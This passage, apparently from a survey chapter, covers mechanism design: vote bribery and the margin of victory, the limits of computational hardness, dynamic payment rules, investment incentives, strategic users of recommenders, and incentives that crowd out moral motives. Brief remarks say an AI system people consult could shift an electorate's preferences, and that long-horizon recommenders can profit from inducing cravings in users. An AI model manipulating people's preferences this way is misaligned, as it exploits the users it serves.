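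The conversions in the budget vote are a bribery problem in which every voter has the same price. Suppose instead that moving a person's ideal budget costs 1 per unit. Getting a budget of 40 then costs 10. Getting a budget of 50 costs 30, which is 20 for the person at 30 and 10 for the person at 40. Getting a budget of 100 costs 70 + 60 + 50 = 180.

*Swap Bribery* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2009) applies the same idea to ranked ballots. In *swap bribery*, the outsider pays a voter to exchange two neighbouring candidates. Each exchange has its own price, so a voter may charge little to swap third and fourth place but a lot to move a favourite out of first. In *shift bribery*, the outsider may pay only to move the outsider's own preferred candidate up. Elkind and colleagues suggest reading both as models of legal campaigning, where the money is spent on persuading voters. The mathematics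 is the same either way, but a secret ballot hinders someone buying votes, who cannot check how the voter voted, while someone who has changed the voter's mind does not need to check.

The *margin of victory* is the smallest number of voters who must change their votes for the result to change. A majority vote between two options is strategy-proof, and its margin is about half the lead. If a million people vote and one side leads by 1,000 votes (0.1%), converting 501 voters reverses the result. Leads this small are not very rare. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (Boehmer, Bredereck et al., 2022) cites a Wikipedia list of 313 political elections that were decided by less than 0.1% of the voters.

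Boehmer and colleagues also argue that the margin is too coarse, and compare two elections in which the candidate with most first places wins. In both, 50 voters put candidate a first and 49 put b first, so the margin is one. In the first election, a's supporters rank b second, so b wins if one of them swaps their top two. In the second, a's supporters rank b last, and Boehmer and colleagues conclude that one of them must change drastically. But b also wins if two of a's supporters swap a with their second choice, which leaves a with 48 votes and b with 49. No voter's ranking of b changes. With ten candidates, this takes two swaps of adjacent candidates instead of nine. Shift bribery doesn't count this change, because it allows only swaps that involve the candidate being promoted.

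Boehmer and colleagues prefer to change votes at random and measure how often the original winner still wins. They test five rules on artificial elections. The rule that elects the candidate with the most first places produces the least robust winners, while Copeland's rule, which compares candidates in pairs and counts wins and losses, usually produces the most robust. They also treat Formula 1 seasons as elections in which races are the voters. In some seasons, the champion loses the title 22% of the time after an average of five random swaps, across the whole season, between drivers who finished next to each other.

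Random change is a poor model of influence by a single designer. Boehmer and colleagues alter each vote independently, so many of the alterations cancel out. One system that talks to a whole electorate might push everyone in the same direction, intentionally or not, and those changes would not cancel out. This is the case in which the median moves by the full d.

### What computational hardness protects

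Many results in this field are proofs that bribery is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for solving every instance would yield fast methods for a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Researchers have treated this hardness as a possible defense, since an attacker who cannot work out whom to bribe may fail.

How well computational difficulty protects against bribery depends on small details. Faliszewski and colleagues found in 2006 that if the candidate with the most first places wins and some votes weigh more than others, as with shareholders, bribery is easy to compute when every voter costs the same. If voters also have different prices, it is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Elkind and colleagues found that swap bribery is easy under the rule that counts first places, but NP-complete when each voter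 gives a point to each of their top three candidates. Shift bribery is easy under that second rule, but even shift bribery is NP-complete under the *Borda count*, where each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival the voter ranks below that candidate.

These results concern finding the cheapest plan in the worst case, but a designer usually needs less than that. In the Borda count, moving the favourite up one place on a ballot gives the favourite a point and takes one from a single rival, so it closes the gap to that rival by two points and to every other rival by one. If the smallest winning plan has k moves, no gap was wider than 2k, and *any* 2k moves will win. Elkind and colleagues build on this to give a fast method whose plan costs at most twice the minimum. *Approximation and Hardness of Shift-Bribery* (2019) shows how to get as close to the minimum as one likes for every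 rule that awards points by position, but also that good approximations are hard to find for Copeland's rule. Elkind and colleagues also show that when the number of candidates is fixed and small, even the exact cheapest swap bribery is easy to find under any ordinary rule that treats voters alike.

Hardness also tends to disappear when voters have single-peaked preferences, the setting where the median rule works. *The Shield that Never Was* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2009) showed that many NP-hardness results vanish in this setting, both for misreporting by groups of voters and for *control*, which means adding or removing voters or candidates. *Reinstating Combinatorial Protections for Manipulation and Bribery* (2015) reports the same pattern for bribery. Some hard cases remain, such as the one with weighted and priced voters, according to *The Complexity of Manipulative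 Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2011).

A referee asked the 2009 group why single-peaked electorates should not simply use median voting, which gives nobody a reason to vote insincerely. The group answered that real voting rules are usually fixed in advance, and that strategy-proofness "does not say anything about a rule's resistance to control". It doesn't establish resistance to influence either. Under median voting, working out whom to convert is trivial, so the only protection is the number of people who must be converted and how far their preferences must move.

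Computational hardness offers even less protection in large electorates. *Continuous Computational Social Choice* (Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues, 2026) replaces individual voters with a continuous population, so that a campaign can shift any fraction of a group. Shift bribery under the Borda count then becomes easy to compute, and so does swap bribery when every swap costs the same. Part of the hardness came from having to bribe whole numbers of people, which hardly matters among millions. Borda swap bribery remains NP-hard when swaps can have arbitrary prices, even if only one type of voter is open to persuasion.

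All these models assume the outsider knows everyone's ranking and price list. A campaign manager rarely does, and that ignorance probably protects voters better in practice than computational hardness does. It would protect them less against an AI system they consult every day. The standard models also treat voters as independent, so they may overstate the price of influence. *Shift Bribery over Social Networks* (2025) links voters by social ties of varying strength. If the person at 40 in the budget vote takes their opinions from the person at 30, the outsider can get a budget of 50 by converting one person instead of two.

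A more reassuring result comes from *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017), which finds that bribery stays intractable even in two restricted versions where the briber is frugal, and argues that this supports the idea that bribery "may be infeasible in practice". That seems right only when the attacker needs the cheapest plan, or one close to it, and the voting rule makes even a near-cheapest plan hard to compute. An influencer for whom one more conversation costs almost nothing doesn't need the cheapest plan.

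Computational hardness can also hinder the people checking an election, because the margin of victory is NP-hard to compute under some rules. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (Dey and Narahari, 2015) shows that a sample of the votes can quickly give a good estimate, even for Copeland's rule, where the exact margin is NP-hard to compute. Officials usually respond to a narrow margin with a recount or an audit, but neither would reveal that somebody had changed the voters' minds, because every ballot would be genuine.

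## Preferences that change between rounds or by people's own investment

The votes and auctions discussed so far each ran once, and any influence on people's preferences came beforehand, from outside. But many rules apply to the same people repeatedly, and what a person gets in one round can change what they want in the next, even if no one tries to influence them. People also deliberately change how much an outcome is worth to them, as when someone trains for a job before applying for it.

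### Two days with a streaming service

A streaming service gives a viewer whatever she reports wanting most. On Monday, she values watching a gambling stream that night at 10 and a documentary at 9. For Tuesday, she currently values a documentary at 9 and a gambling stream at 0, because she doesn't want to become someone who watches gambling streams every night. But whatever she watches on Monday becomes her favourite on Tuesday. After a gambling stream she will value another at 10, and after a documentary she will value another at 9. In both cases, she will value the other option at 2.

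If she is honest on both days, she watches gambling streams on both. If she falsely claims on Monday to prefer documentaries, she watches documentaries on both days, and on Tuesday she can get one by reporting honestly.

| Monday's report | What she watches | Total by Monday's preferences | Total by each day's own preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Gambling, gambling | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
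| Claims to prefer documentaries | Documentary, documentary | 9 + 9 = 18 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

The lie gains her 8 if we evaluate the outcomes by Monday's preferences, but loses her 2 if we evaluate each day's outcome by that day's preferences. On any single day the rule is strategy-proof, since the only participant gets what she asks for. Over two days, whether it is strategy-proof depends on which preferences we use to evaluate the outcomes. The inequality that defines strategy-proofness has one symbol, θᵢ, for those preferences, and here it could stand for Monday's preferences or each day's own. Philosophers disagree about which should count, but the definition can be applied with either.

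The best plan by Monday's preferences is a gambling stream on Monday and a documentary on Tuesday, worth 19. The service could offer this plan by taking binding instructions on Monday for both days. This rule is strategy-proof by Monday's preferences, but on Tuesday the viewer asks for a gambling stream and the service refuses.

### Payments when types respond to outcomes

In the standard models of dynamic mechanism design, where types change between rounds, people value each round's outcome according to their type in that round, and the outcome can change their later types. Yoon (2020), in *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains*, describes a general model of this kind. In every period, each person reports a type, the designer picks an outcome a, and each person makes a payment. Person i gets vᵢ(θᵢ, a) minus the payment, where θᵢ is i's type in that period. A discount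 factor δ, below 1, reduces the weight of later periods. The law of motion gives the probability of each person's next type, given their present type and the outcome.

Let W(θ) be the most that everyone together can expect to get from now on when their present types are θ:

W(θ) = maxₐ [ Σⱼ vⱼ(θⱼ, a) + δ E(W(θ′) | θ, a) ]

Here θ′ stands for the next period's types. The designer always picks the outcome a that achieves this maximum. Let W₋ᵢ be the same quantity for everybody except i, and let b be the outcome that would be best for everybody except i. In the *dynamic pivot mechanism*, which Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki published in 2010, person i then pays

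zᵢ = [ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(θⱼ, b) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(θⱼ, a) ] + δ [ E(W₋ᵢ | b) − E(W₋ᵢ | a) ].

The first bracket is what the others lose today because i takes part, which is the ordinary VCG payment. The second is what they lose from tomorrow on because today's outcome leaves them with different types than they would otherwise have had.

For example, suppose the viewer, A, shares the screen with a flatmate, B, who values a documentary at 3 and a gambling stream at 0 on both days, whatever they watch. Without discounting, and valuing each day by the preferences held that day, gambling streams on both days are worth 20 to them together, and documentaries on both days are worth 18 + 6 = 24. Switching after one day is worse than either, so the service shows documentaries. A pays nothing, since B alone would also have chosen documentaries. B pays 2, all of it on Monday: 1 because A gets a documentary worth 9 to her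 that day instead of a gambling stream worth 10, and 1 because her Tuesday will be worth 9 instead of 10.

By Monday's preferences, B makes A better off. Without B, A would have ended up watching gambling streams, for a total of 10, and with B she gets 18. The rule still charges B 2, because it values A's Tuesday by the tastes she would have had that day without B.

Yoon proves that no one gains by lying when the others are honest. In that case, person i's total payoff equals W minus an amount that i's report cannot change. The designer maximises W when it has the true types, so a false report can only lower i's payoff or leave it the same. For example, if A exaggerated her liking for gambling streams on Monday, she would get two of them, worth 20 in total, but pay 3 a day for what B missed. That would leave her with 14, compared with 18 if she were honest.

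This guarantee, *periodic ex post incentive compatibility*, is weaker than strategy-proofness. In each period, honesty is best whatever types the others now have and whatever has happened before, but only if the others report honestly, and only on average over the ways types may change. The others' honesty matters because people can react to one another's earlier reports. Suppose B decides to report honestly on Tuesday only if A exaggerated on Monday, and otherwise to claim that a gambling stream is worth 100. If A is honest, she gets a documentary on Monday, worth 9, and a gambling stream on Tuesday, which is now worth only 2 to her. She would do better to exaggerate and take the 14. B cannot do this in a one-shot auction, because B has to bid without seeing A's bid.

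Yoon shows that the dynamic pivot mechanism belongs to a family of rules with the same guarantee. The family also includes the *team mechanism* of Athey and Segal (2013), which pays each person, in every period, the sum of the others' values, so everyone's payoff equals the group's total. With the two flatmates, the designer would pay out 24, as much as the two get from watching.

### What the dynamic guarantee assumes

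The designer must know the law of motion to calculate W. Suppose the service assumes the viewer's tastes are constant, but a night of gambling streams leaves her so jaded that nothing is worth more than 1 to her on Tuesday. Measured by her preferences on each day, she then gets 10 + 1 = 11 if she is honest and 18 if she falsely asks for documentaries. She gains by lying because she knows how her tastes will change and the service is wrong about it. Robust mechanism design set out to remove the need for this kind of shared knowledge, but dynamic rules require some of it again.

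In Yoon's model, how a person's type changes between rounds depends on their true type and on the outcome, but not directly on their report. So the model doesn't cover a system whose questions change what people want, as a long conversation about their preferences might, unless the designer counts the questions as outcomes.

The designer must also stick to the announced rule in every later period. If the service used A's honest report on Monday to work out how much she would pay on Tuesday, and then charged her that amount, she would have a reason to hide her tastes on Monday. Each person's payoff must also depend only on their own type. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2015) notes that the pivot mechanism rests on this assumption, which fails in a case like the oil field.

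The choice of which self's preferences count has the largest effect on outcomes. If one number in the flatmates' example changes, so that a gambling stream on Monday raises the value of another on Tuesday to 20, gambling streams on both days are worth 30 in total. This beats 24, so the service shows them. A pays B's loss of 6 and keeps 24, so she still does best by being honest. But by her Monday preferences, the value of her viewing has fallen from 18 to 10, before any payment. No one has broken a rule or set out to manipulate her. The designer is maximising total value, and the easiest way to raise it is to give A a stronger craving. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that recommenders trained over long horizons have a similar direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy.

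### Who keeps the gain from a predictable change in taste

A designer that wants revenue has to work out how much it must leave to its customers. Yoon (2021), in *Dynamic mechanism design*, derives the answer for one buyer and two periods. In a one-shot sale, a buyer with a higher type can always pretend to have a slightly lower one, so the seller has to leave honest buyers a payoff that rises with their type at the rate ∂v/∂θ. With two periods the rate becomes

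dU₁/dθ₁ = ∂v(θ₁, a₁)/∂θ₁ − δ ∫ [∂v(θ₂, a₂)/∂θ₂] · [∂F₂(θ₂ | θ₁, a₁)/∂θ₁] dθ₂,

where U₁ is the honest buyer's total payoff and F₂ is the law of motion, written as the probability that tomorrow's type is at most θ₂. The extra term is there because a buyer who knows today's type also knows something about tomorrow's. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014) gave a general version, the *dynamic envelope formula*.

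A film club, for example, sells everyone a film tonight and another tomorrow. A buyer's value for tomorrow's film is half their value for tonight's plus a random amount. Ignoring discounting, someone who values tonight's film at 10 expects to be 3 better off than someone who values it at 8, with 2 from tonight's film and 1 from tomorrow's.

Now suppose tonight's film ends on a cliffhanger that raises everyone's value for tomorrow's film by 2. The derivative in the formula holds the outcome a₁ fixed and varies only the buyer's own type, so the gap between the two buyers is still 3. If the club was already charging as much as it could without losing its least keen customer, it can now raise the combined price for the two nights by 2. If it does, the buyers are as well off as before by the values they have on each night, but 2 worse off by the values they would have had without the cliffhanger.

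In these models, buyers keep some surplus only because they know things about themselves that the seller doesn't. If the seller causes a change in taste and can predict it, buyers have no private information about that change, so the seller can capture all of the added willingness to pay.

### People who invest in their own values

Strategy-proofness has an advantage when people change their own values. In *Strategy-Proofness, Investment Efficiency, and Marginal Returns*, Hatfield, Kojima and Kominers (2015) prove that a rule that always picks the outcome with the highest total value leads people to make efficient investments beforehand if and only if it is strategy-proof.

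In the earlier second-price auction, A values the item at 10 and B values it at 8. If the item is a piano, lessons costing 3 might raise its value to A to 14. Without lessons, A wins, pays 8 and gains 2. With lessons, she gains 14 − 8 − 3 = 3, which is 1 more. The total value created also rises by 1, from 10 to 14 − 3 = 11. The two increases match because A's price depends only on B's bid, so she pays the whole cost of the lessons and keeps the whole benefit.

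A rule that isn't strategy-proof breaks this match. Suppose the winner pays an amount halfway between the two values, and the auctioneer can see the true values, so nobody can lie. Without lessons, A pays 9 and gains 1. With lessons, she pays 11 and gains 14 − 11 − 3 = 0, so she won't take them. The lessons raise her price by 2. If the auctioneer couldn't see the values, a bidder with a value of 14 would save the same 2 by claiming a value of 10. The rule discourages lessons and encourages lying because the winner's price rises with her own value.

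Hatfield and colleagues also give an approximate version of the result, in which a rule that is nearly strategy-proof and nearly efficient leads to nearly efficient investment. One consequence is that an auction with one price for all buyers leads to nearly efficient investment in a large market.

None of this extends to the seller.

| Who spends, and on what | Spender's gain | Change in total value, after costs |
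|---|---|---|
| A spends 3 to raise A's own value from 10 to 14 | 1 | 1 |
| B spends 1 to raise B's own value from 8 to 9.9 | −1 | −1 |
| The seller spends 1 to raise B's value from 8 to 9.9 | 0.9 | −1 |
| The seller spends 1 to raise A's value from 10 to 14 | −1 | 3 |

The seller's spending on B only transfers 1.9 from A to the seller. No one ends up with anything they value more, and the money spent on persuasion is gone. The seller could spend 1 to make the piano worth 14 to A, but won't, because the price would stay at 8. The theorem depends on bidders being unable to change their own prices, but the seller can change A's price by persuading B.

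Even for the bidders, the theorem treats an acquired value like any other. If B spends 1 on acquiring a taste for pianos that raises B's value from 8 to 12, B outbids A and pays 10. B's gain and the gain in total value are both 1 measured by B's new value, and both −3 measured by the old one. This is hardly a problem if B spent the money on piano lessons. It is more awkward if B acquired a habit, though B at least chose it and paid for it.

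### When efficient investment fails

The theorem ensures that efficient investment is an equilibrium, where no one gains by changing plans alone, but it doesn't rule out worse equilibria. Tomoeda (2016), in *Implementation of Efficient Investments in Mechanism Design*, gives the example of two firms bidding for a spectrum licence in an auction with a rising price. Making the licence worth x to itself costs the first firm x²/6 and the second x²/4. The first firm does best by investing until the licence is worth 3, for a net profit of 3/2, and the second by investing until it is worth 2, for a net profit of 1. Total value is highest if only the first firm invests.

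But suppose the costlier firm has already invested and now values the licence at 2. The cheaper firm would have to pay 2 to win, which is more than the 3/2 it could make, so it stays out. The costlier firm wins at a price of zero, and neither firm wants to change its plan. Tomoeda proves that when all investment happens before the licence is allocated, no rule that always gives it to the firm with the highest value can exclude outcomes like this.

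Tomoeda's remedy is to let firms invest after the auction as well as before it. The firm with the lower investment cost can then bid up to 3/2, because it will invest if it wins. A rival that had already spent 1 to raise its value to 2 would end up with 2 − 1 − 3/2 = −1/2 if it outbid that firm. The rule must satisfy what Tomoeda calls *commitment-proofness*, which is weaker than strategy-proofness. It requires that nobody can gain by paying a third party in advance in return for refunds that depend on the outcome. Such a contract makes a person act as if they had different preferences.

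The match between private and total gain also depends on the rule picking exactly the best outcome, which many real rules only approximate. *Investment Incentives in Near-Optimal Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Kominers and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a cargo hold that has room for 20 units. Three owners have items worth 11, 11 and 12, of sizes 10, 10 and 11. A *greedy* rule packs items in order of value per unit of size and stops at the first one that doesn't fit. Each winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. This auction is strategy-proof. At first it packs the two items worth 11, for the best possible total of 22.

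Then the third owner can spend 1 to raise the value of the third item to 14. Any bid above 12.1 puts that item first in line, so the owner invests, pays 12.1 and comes out 0.9 ahead. The item takes up 11 units, which leaves no room for either of the others. The hold used to carry a value of 22 and now carries 14, or 13 after the cost of the investment, so the total falls by 9.

The outcome can be much worse. Akbarpour and colleagues prove that a rule can come arbitrarily close to the best total for any given values, yet lose almost everything once a single bidder can invest. For example, suppose three items worth 1, 50 and 50 all fit in the hold. The rule packs everything unless one item accounts for at least 99% of the total value, in which case it packs only that item, so it never loses more than 1% of what is possible. The owner of the first item pays nothing, since the item gets in even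 at a value of zero. If the owner spends 9,998 to raise the item's value to 10,000, the owner gains 1. But the item now makes up just over 99% of the total, so the rule drops the other two, and total value after costs falls from 101 to 2.

The problem here is what Akbarpour and colleagues call a *bossy negative externality*: a bidder changes their own value and makes things worse for others, while their own result stays the same. They show that if a rule excludes such effects, its worst-case guarantee survives investment by one bidder. The greedy rule excludes them. When no item takes up more than 11 of 20 units, it always secures at least 45% of the best total, so 13 out of 22, or 59%, is within the guarantee. In 2017, the United States used a rule that also excludes these effects to buy broadcast rights back from television stations for about $10.1 billion. Anyone who lets a neural network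 learn a rule, as in the work that Tacchetti and colleagues review, should check for bossy effects separately. A learned rule will usually be only approximately optimal, and it can score well on fixed values but do badly once people start to invest.

### People who manage their recommenders

Many real viewers act like the one who asked for documentaries on Monday with Tuesday in mind. In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) surveyed TikTok users through an online work platform. Nearly 60% described actively curating their feeds, choosing what to watch or like partly for its effect on later recommendations. Some liked videos they didn't enjoy because they wanted to see more of that kind. Others hid real interests, such as religion, that they preferred to pursue elsewhere.

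They also explain why this happens even when the recommender's goal matches its users' own. In their model, a recommender first shows a mixture of clips and records what people watch, then picks one kind of clip for each person. Take a minority viewer who likes nine in ten mainstream clips, nine in ten clips from a niche, and none of the majority's favourites. If she watches whatever she likes, there is a 19% chance that she ends the learning phase having watched something mainstream and nothing from the niche, and the recommender then treats her as part of the majority. That mistake would reduce her enjoyment by 1.8. Skipping every mainstream clip avoids this expected loss of about 0.35 and reduces her enjoyment by only 0.3, so she skips clips she would have liked.

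Haupt and colleagues conclude that a user who wants niche recommendations will watch even niche clips she dislikes. In their numerical example she has no reason to, since someone who has watched nothing mainstream already counts as a niche viewer. Several people in the survey still reported doing this. Haupt and colleagues also prove, for two groups of users, that each member of a group would do at least as well if the group's other members watched honestly, because distorted viewing makes a group's tastes look more extreme than they are.

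*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that gives better evidence on how people behave. The researchers built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions. The researchers told half of them that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing.

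People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes on average than those who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. People who thought likes mattered rated 11.7 songs, while those who thought listening time mattered rated 6.4. The listening-time group had heard nothing about likes, so they were probably not just doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

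The experiment establishes that people adapt to what they believe about an algorithm, but rating more songs isn't lying, since someone may simply take more trouble to be clear when it counts. The evidence of misreporting comes from the follow-up survey, in which people described their habits on real platforms. One had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they liked the band. About 47% described behaviour that the researchers counted as strategic, 28% did not, and the rest were unclear. ChatGPT classified the answers, and its results varied a good deal between runs, so the 47% is a rough figure.

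By contrast, *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, a 2023 paper on recommenders and mechanism design, argues that strategic behaviour by users, if it exists at all, is probably limited, because few people will make the effort to work out how a whole platform responds. The two surveys are strong evidence that the behaviour exists, but it is still unclear how much it distorts the data on a large platform. Cen and colleagues did not test whether it gets users better recommendations. Strategic behaviour can also be cooperative. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models users who distort their ratings to change what the system shows other people, and finds that this leaves no user in the model worse off.

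In nearly all of this work, users' true preferences stay fixed. Users misreport to get more of what they already like, as with the user in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) who avoids clicking on comedy videos she enjoys because the clicks would spoil her later recommendations. The viewer in the two-day example instead lies to control what she will come to like. A few survey answers are closer to her case. One TikTok user pressed "like" on animal videos and comedy for a while whenever the feed got too dark, and one of the music listeners wrote, "what I like today might not be what I will like tomorrow." Neither study can separate the two motives, because the behaviour looks the same from the platform's side.

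The difference affects which remedies work. Haupt and colleagues propose that platforms give minority tastes extra weight, choose the first clips more carefully, and offer an automatic incognito mode, which lets people watch something without affecting their recommendations. Incognito mode would help the niche viewer, who could enjoy mainstream clips without being misclassified. It would not help the viewer of gambling streams. If she watched one incognito on Monday, the service would have no record of it, but she would still want another on Tuesday and ask for it.

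## Incentives that change people's motives

The terms of a rule can also change what people want, even without advertising, repeated rounds or anyone's investment. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reported that after day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late. One possible explanation, which the title hints at, is that parents who pay for being late stop feeling that they are imposing on the staff. Bowles and Hwang cite the case in *Social preferences and public economics* (2008).

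Economists usually design incentives under the *separability assumption*, which holds that a payment or fine changes the costs and benefits of an action but not people's moral motives, so self-interested and moral motives add up. Bowles and Hwang trace the assumption back to the classical economists and philosophers. David Hume advised in 1742 that anyone designing a government should suppose every man to be a knave, though he admitted that this was "false in fact". If incentives leave virtue alone, Hume's advice is safe, because any virtue people have is a bonus.

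Strategy-proof rules that use payments also rely on separability. Suppose a town uses the VCG rule to choose between a park and a road. A resident who would otherwise have considered the neighbours' children may think only of her own household once the form asks her to state a value in money. Reporting that value honestly is still her best strategy, but under a different rule the same residents might have reported different values, and the town might perhaps have chosen differently. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer published experiments on this kind of concern in "The incompatibility of incentive compatible devices and ethical behavior" (1995).

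### How a subsidy can weaken the motive it adds to

In Bowles and Hwang's model, each citizen chooses a contribution a to a public project and receives a subsidy s for each unit contributed. The citizen also has moral reasons to contribute, which are worth

a(v + λs).

Here v is the strength of the moral motive when there is no subsidy, and λ measures how much each unit of subsidy changes it. Citizens contribute until the cost of one more unit equals everything they get from it. If φ is a citizen's own benefit from the project per unit contributed, that means

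marginal cost = φ + v + s + λs = φ + v + (1 + λ)s.

Each unit of subsidy therefore adds 1 + λ to the citizen's motivation. If λ is 0, separability holds. If λ is above 0, the subsidy strengthens the moral motive, which economists call *crowding in*. If λ is between −1 and 0, the subsidy weakens the moral motive (*crowding out*) but still raises contributions, though by less than a planner who assumes separability would expect. If λ is below −1, the subsidy destroys more motivation than it adds, and contributions fall. Bowles and Hwang call this *strong crowding out* and put the Haifa fines in this category.

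Suppose a government wants people to train in first aid for a certain number of hours, and the last hour costs the least motivated person it needs 24. That person's own benefit from the hour is 4 and the moral motive is worth 14, which leaves a shortfall of 6. To reach the target, (1 + λ)s must equal the shortfall, so

s = shortfall / (1 + λ).

| λ | Moral motive with a subsidy of 6 | Total motivation with a subsidy of 6 | Subsidy needed to reach 24 |
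|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 | 27 | 4 |
| 0 | 14 | 24 | 6 |
| −0.5 | 11 | 21 | 12 |
| −1.5 | 5 | 15 | none works |

A *naive* planner, who assumes separability, pays 6 whatever λ is, while a *sophisticated* planner, who knows that λ is −0.5, pays 12. The sophisticated planner pays more because crowding out weakens the incentive, so a larger payment is needed to get the same effect.

A naive planner could reach a payment of 12 by trial and error. After paying 6, the planner finds that motivation is still 3 short and pays 3 more, which raises motivation by only 1.5, and so on. The payments 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … add up to 12. But if λ is −1.5, the same method increases the shortfall with each payment. The first 6 lowers total motivation from 18 to 15, so the shortfall grows to 9. Paying another 9 lowers motivation to 10.5. The sophisticated planner would pay nothing and give up on reaching the target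 by subsidy.

### When crowding out calls for smaller incentives

Critics of incentives, such as Richard Titmuss in his 1971 study of blood donation, argued that governments should use them less because they undermine people's values. Bowles and Hwang find that this can be right when the planner has no fixed target and wants to maximise the citizens' total welfare. For n identical citizens, the best subsidy, if it is above zero, satisfies

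[(n − 1)φ′ − s] × (1 + λ)/(g″ − nφ″) + aλ = c′(s).

The right-hand side is the cost of administering a slightly larger subsidy. On the left, (n − 1)φ′ is the benefit to all other citizens when one citizen contributes one more unit, and s is the contributor's net cost for that unit, after subtracting their own benefit and satisfaction. The fraction is how much a citizen's contribution rises per unit of subsidy, where g″ and φ″ measure how fast the marginal cost of contributing and the marginal benefit of the project change. The last term, aλ, is the change in the satisfaction people take in contributing.

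Crowding out makes the fraction smaller and the last term negative, and both are reasons to pay less. But it also lowers contributions. If an additional contribution matters more when there are fewer of them, φ′ rises, which is a reason to pay more. For example, one more trained first-aider hardly matters in a town with 500 but may matter a great deal in a town with three.

Crowding out can raise or lower the best subsidy. Bowles and Hwang simulate 10,000 citizens whose project has strongly diminishing returns. The best subsidy is 0.671 under separability (λ = 0), peaks at 0.771 near λ = −0.91, then drops quickly to zero as λ approaches −1. When the project's benefits rise linearly with contributions, the best subsidy falls steadily as crowding out gets worse, as Titmuss would have expected. Even where crowding out raises the best subsidy, contributions can be low. With λ = −0.9, the best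 subsidy is 0.769, but citizens contribute only 2.4% of the maximum, compared with 21.5% when λ = 0.

So far, crowding out has grown with the size of the subsidy. *Optimal Incentives with State-Dependent Preferences* (Hwang and Bowles, 2014) adds a second kind, called *categorical*, in which any incentive, however small, weakens the moral motive. Suppose any payment at all takes 3 off the first-aid trainee's moral motive, but larger payments do no further harm. Reaching the target now takes a payment of 6 + 3 = 9. A payment of 2 is worse than no payment, since it adds 2 and removes 3. Hwang and Bowles find that categorical crowding out calls for larger incentives in a wider range of cases, including those where the project's net benefits have diminishing returns, because it doesn't reduce the effect of each further unit of subsidy.

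### What experiments have found

The fullest evidence in this literature comes from *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012), in which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes collected every experiment by economists they could find that allowed a test of separability. The 50 studies had more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries, and nearly all used games in which one person's choices affect what others earn.

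Crowding out is easy to miss in such experiments because an incentive can raise contributions, but by much less than it should. Irlenbusch and Ruchala (2008) had 192 German students contribute to a group project with no bonus, a low bonus for the highest contributor, or a high one. The table compares their average contributions with what purely self-interested players would have given, and with what separability predicts if the students' extra generosity was the same in all three conditions.

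| Bonus | Self-interested players | Separability | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 37 | 37 |
| Low (12) | 30 | 42 | 38 |
| High (60) | 50 | 62 | 53 |

The high bonus raised contributions by 43%, but to less than the 62 that separability predicted. The students gave only slightly more than selfish players would have. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that crowding out reduced the effect of each extra unit of bonus by 26%, and that simply having a bonus removed 21% of the students' extra generosity. These estimates are rough because they depend on a straight line drawn through two averages.

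An incentive may reveal something unwelcome about the person who offers it. Fehr and Rockenbach (2003) had German students play a game in which an "investor" gives money to a "trustee", the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to return. Some investors could threaten to fine a trustee who returned too little. For a given investment, trustees returned less when the investor threatened the fine and more when the investor could have threatened it but declined. Only a third of these investors declined, and they earned 50% more than those who made the threat. The investors chose for themselves whether to threaten a fine, so part of the gap in earnings may reflect differences between the investors.

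Incentives can also interfere with the pleasure of doing something freely. In a 2008 experiment by Warneken and Tomasello, children under two eagerly helped an adult reach an object, but their rate of helping fell by 40% after they had received a toy for it. Psychologists have argued over how general this effect is. Edward Deci and colleagues published a meta-analysis of experiments on rewards and intrinsic motivation in 1999, and Judy Cameron and colleagues subtitled their 2001 paper on the same question "the myth continues".

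Crowding in is less common, but Bowles and Polanía-Reyes found it in nearly a third of the studies. Juan Camilo Cárdenas ran a game in rural Colombia with villagers who share natural resources. Without a fine, they took 44% less of the game's shared resource than selfish players would have taken. With a small fine for taking too much, they took 55% less than selfish players facing the same fine would have. Raising the fine had almost no further effect, so the fine probably worked as a reminder that everyone shared the resource. A designer therefore can't infer the sign of λ just from a rule's use of a fine.

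Outside the laboratory, incentives often work almost exactly as standard theory predicts, as with Tunisian sharecroppers and American windshield installers. But fines meant to shorten hospital stays in Norway lengthened them. In December 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days, and firefighters' sick days rose from 6,432 in one year to 13,431 in the next. The increase is weak evidence that the limit itself damaged their sense of duty, because the department also cancelled their holiday bonuses in the meantime.

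Bowles and Polanía-Reyes acknowledge that their survey can't establish how common crowding out is in real economies. Economists designed these games to involve sharing and cooperation, so there was some generosity to crowd out. A buyer choosing between two brands of soap may have no moral motive for a price to affect. Several experiments also found more crowding out among people who were already more generous. If that pattern holds, crowding out probably matters less in a second-price auction for a piano than in a vote on a park, where many people care about more than their own benefit.

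### Temporary and lasting changes

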